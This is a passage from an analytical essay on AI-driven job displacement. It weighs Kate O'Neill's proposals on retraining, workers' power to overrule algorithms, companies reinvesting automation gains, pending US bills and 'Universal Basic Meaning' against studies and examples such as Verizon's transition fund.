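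Trainees who aimed for another highly exposed occupation gained 29 per cent less, about $1,040 per quarter. The study counts an occupation as "AI-intensive" if AI could perform its tasks, whether or not anyone in it uses AI, so this result doesn't show a penalty for learning AI skills or contradict Lightcast's premium. The most exposed group included customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. Hyman and colleagues attribute the recent gains mainly to people moving into less exposed work, and a course in prompting won't prepare a cashier to make that move.

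Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, are much less optimistic about the same government scheme. They analysed 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 and scored each participant from −1 to 1, based equally on the change in their wages and whether their new job involved less routine work. The median score was 0.01, or almost no change. About 27 per cent of participants returned to the same occupation and 45 per cent to the same industry.

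The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Only about 5 per cent of the participants in Jacobs and Canedy's study received any training, so the study's median mostly describes people who got help finding a job. Jacobs and Canedy also measured routine work rather than exposure to AI, and had no matched comparison group. Together, the papers suggest that training can raise earnings, but that the American system gives it to few people and rarely moves participants as a whole into safer work.

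The best results in Jacobs and Canedy's data came from employer-led programmes, especially apprenticeships, which made up just 2 per cent of training under the scheme in 2023–24. These results support O'Neill's enthusiasm for public-private partnerships more than they support her library example. Unlike an apprentice, someone who finishes an online course still has to persuade an employer to hire them.

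Some workers in exposed jobs will need less help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million US workers most exposed to AI are in occupations whose workers are relatively well equipped to change jobs. Another 6.1 million are both exposed and poorly equipped to change jobs. An employer with a limited training budget should probably start with staff in this second group, who may also be the least likely to volunteer for training.

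### Whether prompting will remain useful

O'Neill expects people to keep using prompts for the foreseeable future, because most of the agentic systems she sees coming also depend on them. But agents can work from less detailed instructions than earlier chatbots needed. An agent with access to the warehouse manager's files could find the rota, count the staff and ask whether to mention the reasons for the change.

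Phrasing tricks will probably become outdated fastest. O'Neill says "act as a whatever kind of role" is the one part of good prompting that isn't also part of good delegation, and it seems the most likely to become unnecessary. Lightcast also expects technical skills tied to particular models to become outdated quickly, and communication and teamwork to stay valuable.

Knowing what to ask for should stay useful longer than knowing clever prompts. Even a very capable agent can't know that a manager wants to explain the rota in person unless she has told it or written it down somewhere. Clear goals may matter even more with agents, because an agent that has misunderstood can take many wrong steps before anyone checks. A company planning a course now would do better to teach people how to define a result and check it than to give them a library of prompts.

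### The freedom to question an algorithm

Training helps people give instructions to software, but O'Neill devoted much of her May 2022 episode of The Tech Humanist Show to the many workers who take instructions from it. One of her guests, the Wall Street Journal columnist Christopher Mims, used the word "Bezosism" for managing hourly workers with software that monitors them and prompts them to pick packages or flip burgers faster. O'Neill argued that this style of management is a big reason people are demanding more agency at work. She then asked what happens when an algorithm instructs a worker to do something they think is wrong, and whether they will be free to question it.

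Rumman Chowdhury, who then led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, said that whether workers can overrule software depends on their status. A judge who disagrees with a bail recommendation can probably reject it, but a warehouse worker who feels replaceable may fear getting into trouble for overruling the software. Employers therefore have to let workers overrule it without penalty and stop setting targets that workers can meet only by obeying it.

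Mims pointed to Toyota as a successful precedent. The company developed its production system with workers who could stop the assembly line the moment they noticed a problem, and it consulted them on every change to how they worked. A company using AI could give its staff a similar right to overrule the system, and record when they used it and whether they were correct.

O'Neill was less sure about unions. She called them "an imperfect but necessary solution" in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and cited an Economic Policy Institute estimate that unionised workers earn 11.2 per cent more than others. But she found it hard to say whether they would be the best answer in future, because automation may leave only a few people in each department, which would make organising harder. She also saw that those few might have more power. Mims gave the example of the modern dockworker who operates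 a crane and whose absence for a day can cut a terminal's output by a tenth.

The size of a department is a fairly weak reason to doubt unions, since unions can organise across a whole company or industry. O'Neill's better example is "ghost workers", the contractors who moderate content or do similar piecework for technology companies. They often work alone and may not know who they work for, so they have no obvious colleagues to organise with.

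O'Neill suggested that employers who find the idea of a union "scary or expensive" look for other ways to give people agency. Her guest Vanessa Mason, of the Institute for the Future, recommended meetings where staff describe their experience and leaders explain what they will do about it. Such meetings are worth holding, but a manager can listen and still go ahead as planned. The Australian bank's staff had a union to object for them, and the Swedish miners had a legal right to negotiate. Workers without a union would need some comparable right to delay or challenge a change.

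## What is owed to people whose jobs disappear

An employer that chooses tasks carefully and trains its staff well may still need fewer people. O'Neill writes in a list of insights on the KO Insights blog that some companies will gain "tremendous efficiencies" from automation and should "reinvest some of those gains into humanity". Her examples are better customer experiences, job training and basic income experiments, which give a group of people regular cash with no work requirement to study the effects. She also says companies should move people into higher-value roles where possible. The post is undated, but it appears just before her review of 2018 in the blog's archive, so she probably wrote it late that year.

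O'Neill doesn't specify what share of the gains companies should reinvest, for how long, or how this would be enforced, and she doesn't say that the money should go to the people who lost their jobs. A supermarket could replace its cashiers, spend some of the savings on friendlier checkout screens and still follow her proposal. In her 2019 talk, O'Neill said that reinvestment won't always create jobs and "might just be about making those experiences nicer" for people outside the company. A nicer checkout would do very little for the communities of colour and marginalised groups that she warned, in the same talk, were most likely to be affected by displacement.

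### Why companies should share the gains

O'Neill gives several reasons for putting this responsibility on companies. One is that new technology reaches most people only after a business has decided to invest in it. *Tech Humanist* argues more broadly that humanity's future depends "not on benevolent robots but on benevolent businesses", a line reprinted in O'Neill's *Tech Humanist Book Guide*.

In KO Insights' *The Economy Is People*, an excerpt from *A Future So Bright*, O'Neill writes that the pandemic changed how she thinks of the economy, from a monetary abstraction to a system of tools that people use to feed, shelter and provide for themselves. She would measure it by how efficiently it solves their problems. By that standard, a company can't count a layoff as a success just because profits went up. But customers are people too, and a lower phone bill solves a problem for millions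 of them. Her view is a good reason to count the harm to those who lose their jobs, but it doesn't show how to weigh that harm against the benefit to everyone else.

O'Neill comes closer to addressing what a company owes its former staff in her 2025 essay on agentic AI for KO Insights, where she asks whether productivity gains will benefit workers, shareholders and customers alike or concentrate wealth and power. The people who lose their jobs usually had no say in the decision, and they suffer most of the harm while others collect the savings. Support agents whose replies trained the software have an even stronger claim, because they helped produce those savings.

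### What 10 or 30 per cent would buy

Suppose a company cuts 100 jobs that each cost it $70,000 a year in pay and benefits, and spends $1 million a year on the AI system that replaces them. It saves $6 million a year. The World Economic Forum estimated in 2019 that retraining American workers displaced by technology would cost $24,800 each on average, so retraining all 100 workers would cost about $2.5 million.

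| Share reinvested | Amount per year | Per displaced worker | Workers retrained in the first year | Time to pay for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $600,000 | $6,000 | 24 | about 4 years |
| 30% | $1.8 million | $18,000 | 72 | about 17 months |

How long a company reinvests matters about as much as the share it reinvests. A company that reinvested 10 per cent for a single year could retrain 24 of 100 people and do nothing for the other 76. If it divided the money equally as cash instead, each person would get about a month of their old pay and benefits. At 30 per cent, each would get about three months, which is a decent sum to live on while looking for work but less than the average cost of retraining.

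Verizon, the American telephone company, has made a commitment of this kind. In a letter to staff, *Building a stronger Verizon*, its chief executive announced more than 13,000 job cuts and a $20 million fund for the departing employees' training and job searches (Schulman, 2025). The fund comes to at most $1,540 per person, or about 6 per cent of the Forum's estimate. If Verizon saved $60,000 a job, like the company in the example, the fund would be less than 3 per cent of one year's savings.

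According to Verizon's *Reskilling and career transition fund*, former employees can take more than 30,000 online courses and some 80 certificate programmes, practise for interviews and talk to a career coach. These services are useful, and a large company can buy access to online courses cheaply. But courses don't provide an income, and access to the certificate programmes lasts only until December 2026.

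Schulman presented the fund as preparation for "the age of AI", but Verizon said its use of AI had not caused the job cuts, as ARY News reported in *Verizon cutting more than 13,000 jobs as it restructures*. Both statements may be true, but they point to a difficulty with O'Neill's proposal. It applies only to gains from automation and lets each company decide which gains count, so a company that wanted to keep the money could describe the same layoffs as a restructuring. Expecting a company to help everyone it lays off, whatever the reason, would be simpler, since they all need new jobs.

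### The shareholder objection

Cottle, who runs a network of business centres, told O'Neill in their 2025 interview that executives have quarterly reports to produce and shareholders who demand profits. Those who want to survive 36 months of shareholder meetings, he said, "change their attitudes very quickly". He was asking about social and environmental goals in general, but his objection applies equally to sharing the savings from automation.

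O'Neill granted that not everyone in business is trying to make the world better, but argued that responsible companies protect themselves against losses. They avoid causing damage that may come back to hurt them, are ready when governments bring in new rules, and attract customers who care how a company behaves. She has also noticed that some senior executives begin to think about their legacy after enduring enough of these cycles.

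Cottle then challenged O'Neill to name one company whose products people buy because they like how it is run. She offered Unilever, Patagonia and Tom's of Maine, and he accepted Patagonia. All three sell to shoppers who can recognise the brand. A company that processes claims for insurers doesn't sell to shoppers, and hardly anyone outside its town would hear if it laid off half its staff.

O'Neill's reply works when the layoffs are a mistake the company hasn't noticed, such as dismissing the only people who understand its older customers. It doesn't cover layoffs that are still profitable after the company has accounted for lost knowledge, bad publicity and the risk of new laws. The World Economic Forum estimated that American employers could profitably retrain only about a quarter of the workers they were likely to displace. For the other workers, O'Neill would have to rely on the benevolence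 of the business, which Cottle doubted.

Still, the objection is weaker against a modest contribution. The company in the example would be $5.4 million a year better off after giving away 10 per cent of its savings, and most executives would be happy to report that to shareholders. The bigger worry is that a competitor could give away nothing and use the difference to lower its prices.

Legislation could change the costs for every company at once. *Zwicker pitches AI jobs bill* (Bergeron, 2026) describes a New Jersey bill that would make companies report job cuts due to AI and reward them for retraining workers. The reward would help an employer that pays for retraining compete with one that doesn't. Companies may find it easy to evade the reporting rule by calling the cuts a restructuring.

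A bill from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona would instead tax the AI and digital advertising businesses of the largest technology companies and spend the money on programmes for workers and higher unemployment benefits, according to Bramwell's *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The civil rights leader Al Sharpton, who supports the bill, describes the principle in Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) as an obligation of companies that profit from AI to the workers it displaces.

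Kelly's proposed tax on the technology giants would supply the enforcement that O'Neill's proposal lacks, but it would fall on different companies. O'Neill asks employers that save money by automating to share the savings. Under Kelly's tax, an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay nothing directly. However, workers could get help even if their old employer went bankrupt or denied that AI had anything to do with their dismissal.

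### What O'Neill expects from governments

O'Neill says much less about governments than about companies. Near the end of their conversation, Cottle remarked that they had said "company" and "industry" 50 times and forgotten about government. O'Neill agreed that regional and national programmes would be needed as work changes, but she didn't describe one she would like to see. She also mentioned her part in discussions at the United Nations and the World Government Summit. In her essay on agentic AI, she tells companies to build their own safeguards because perfect regulations won't come.

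O'Neill is cautious about basic income. She told Cottle that it would probably have to be one part of a larger system, and that she didn't expect a rigorous debate about it "until we have to, unfortunately". She thinks large-scale job losses in the next few years may at least provide better data for that debate.

So far she is about half right. Congress has begun preparing before any mass unemployment, and CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes a series of bills, many of them meant to create training programmes. Senator Ron Wyden's bill would set minimum federal standards for unemployment benefits, which now vary widely by state. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that people could claim for 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, compared with up to 26 weeks now. These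 are ordinary forms of help, though, and fall far short of a basic income.

Wyden's extension also depends on the national economy, so someone who lost a job to AI while unemployment was low would not get the full 52 weeks, even if their occupation had collapsed. None of this is law yet. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), published by the think tank Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the speed and scale of job losses does not excuse failing to help workers today. That seems right for unemployment insurance and training, which are useful however AI develops, but less clearly right for a basic income, which would cost far more and might turn out to be unnecessary.

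We don't have to wait for a disaster to get evidence for the debate O'Neill wants. In an American trial run by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The people with the larger payments worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others, so most did not give up their jobs. They were less stressed in the first year, but by the second their mental health was no better than the comparison group's. The trial can't show what would happen if jobs were scarce, but it gives some reason to doubt that money alone would keep people well.

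### Universal Basic Meaning

In her essay on Universal Basic Meaning for KO Insights, which probably dates from 2020 or later, O'Neill notes that besides an income, work gives people an identity, a sense of accomplishment and the knowledge that they have provided for their families and contributed something. Surnames such as Carpenter and Baker show how long people have defined themselves by their trades. If automation removes much of this work, people will lose the meaning along with the pay, so she thinks they will need other dependable sources of meaning.

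O'Neill describes Universal Basic Meaning as a "replacement, or reinforcement" for the meaning of work that is "supplied around us". She wants it to enhance people's jobs and everything else they do, and says explicitly that it should not replace jobs. She doesn't offer it as a substitute for money either, and calls basic income an important consideration. She says she is "nearly as concerned" about the loss of meaning as about the financial effects of displacement.

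Universal Basic Meaning was O'Neill's first attempt to answer a question she had raised in *Tech Humanist*. In a passage she reprints in the essay, she imagines a future in which all human work has vanished, asks where people would then find meaning, and concludes only that "we need a better answer".

By January 2022 she was applying the idea to people who were leaving their jobs by choice. In KO Insights' *The Great Resignation and the human future of work*, she notes that 4.5 million Americans quit in November 2021 and suggests that too few people were finding enough meaning at work to make up for what they had lost elsewhere in their lives because of the pandemic. She wants employers to be as committed to making work fulfilling as they are to making it safe. The resignations are weak evidence for her explanation, because people also quit more often when other jobs are plentiful, as they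 were in 2021. The essay also offers little to people who have already been let go.

### Whether people can find meaning elsewhere

Good evidence shows that work provides something besides pay. The economist Reshmaan Hussam and three colleagues ran an experiment with 745 people in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. They gave one group paid work, gave another the same amount in cash, and compared both with a third group. The work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than the cash did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay when offered the chance. People in a refugee camp have unusually little else to do, so the effect may be smaller in a town with clubs, colleges and family nearby. But the experiment supports O'Neill's starting point that replacing someone's wages doesn't replace everything they got from the job.

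Her remedy is more doubtful. Some philosophers and economists are confident that people can find meaning outside work. Danaher, who worries about automation making jobs duller, thinks hobbies, voluntary work and play may even be better sources of it. Scripter (2026) replies in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that even if this is true in principle, it may be little comfort to the people who lose their jobs first.

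Scripter's first reason is that most people live in societies organised around paid work, where a job gives them status, a routine and a way to contribute. An unemployed person can take up gardening, but the neighbours will still ask what they do for a living. The second is that people build up meaning over many years. A translator who has spent three decades learning to make jokes work in Czech has been shaped by doing it. She might enjoy a pottery class, but it wouldn't continue what she had spent her life on.

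Scripter's argument is philosophical and includes no new data. He draws on the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who link the loss of working-class jobs in America to the decline of marriage and community, and to rising deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol. He limits his claim to a transitional period in which some people have lost their jobs and most still have theirs. He accepts that people who grew up in a world without jobs might live perfectly meaningful lives.

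Scripter also cites a much older study directly relevant to O'Neill's idea. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had plenty of time and the local library stopped charging them to borrow books, but they borrowed about half as many as before. They were also very poor, so losing their wages may have done as much harm as losing their work. Even so, they made less use of a good, free source of meaning after they lost their jobs.

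O'Neill would presumably want something more engaging than a library, but the only suppliers she discusses in any detail are companies, which she asks to "automate the meaningful too" when they design services for customers. Such services can make a customer feel welcome or understood, but they can't easily give an unemployed person the sense of contribution that O'Neill lists among the main rewards of work. A former cashier might enjoy a day at a theme park and still feel that nobody needs her, because as a customer she only receives the service.

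O'Neill doesn't say who would pay for Universal Basic Meaning or how anyone could tell whether a person had enough of it. A government can set a basic income at $1,000 a month and hear complaints from people who don't receive it, but no office could rule on whether someone's life had too little meaning, and most people wouldn't want one to try. Meaning therefore can't be guaranteed to everyone, as the word "universal" implies. The idea makes more sense as advice to companies and town planners about what to protect when jobs disappear.

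If people who lose their jobs miss being useful most, the most direct remedy is other useful work. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar that would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and price their services. If AI caused mass unemployment, the government would use the revenue to fund jobs building homes and infrastructure and caring for children and elderly people. Many of those jobs would clearly help people, but a laid-off accountant might not be able or willing to do them.

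The economist Daniel Susskind warns in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) that the connection between work and meaning varies widely from person to person, and that the choice between a basic income and guaranteed jobs depends on what policymakers assume about that connection. Someone who hated their warehouse job may welcome the money and free time, while a colleague may want another job right away. A government that could afford both would do best to offer both and let people choose.
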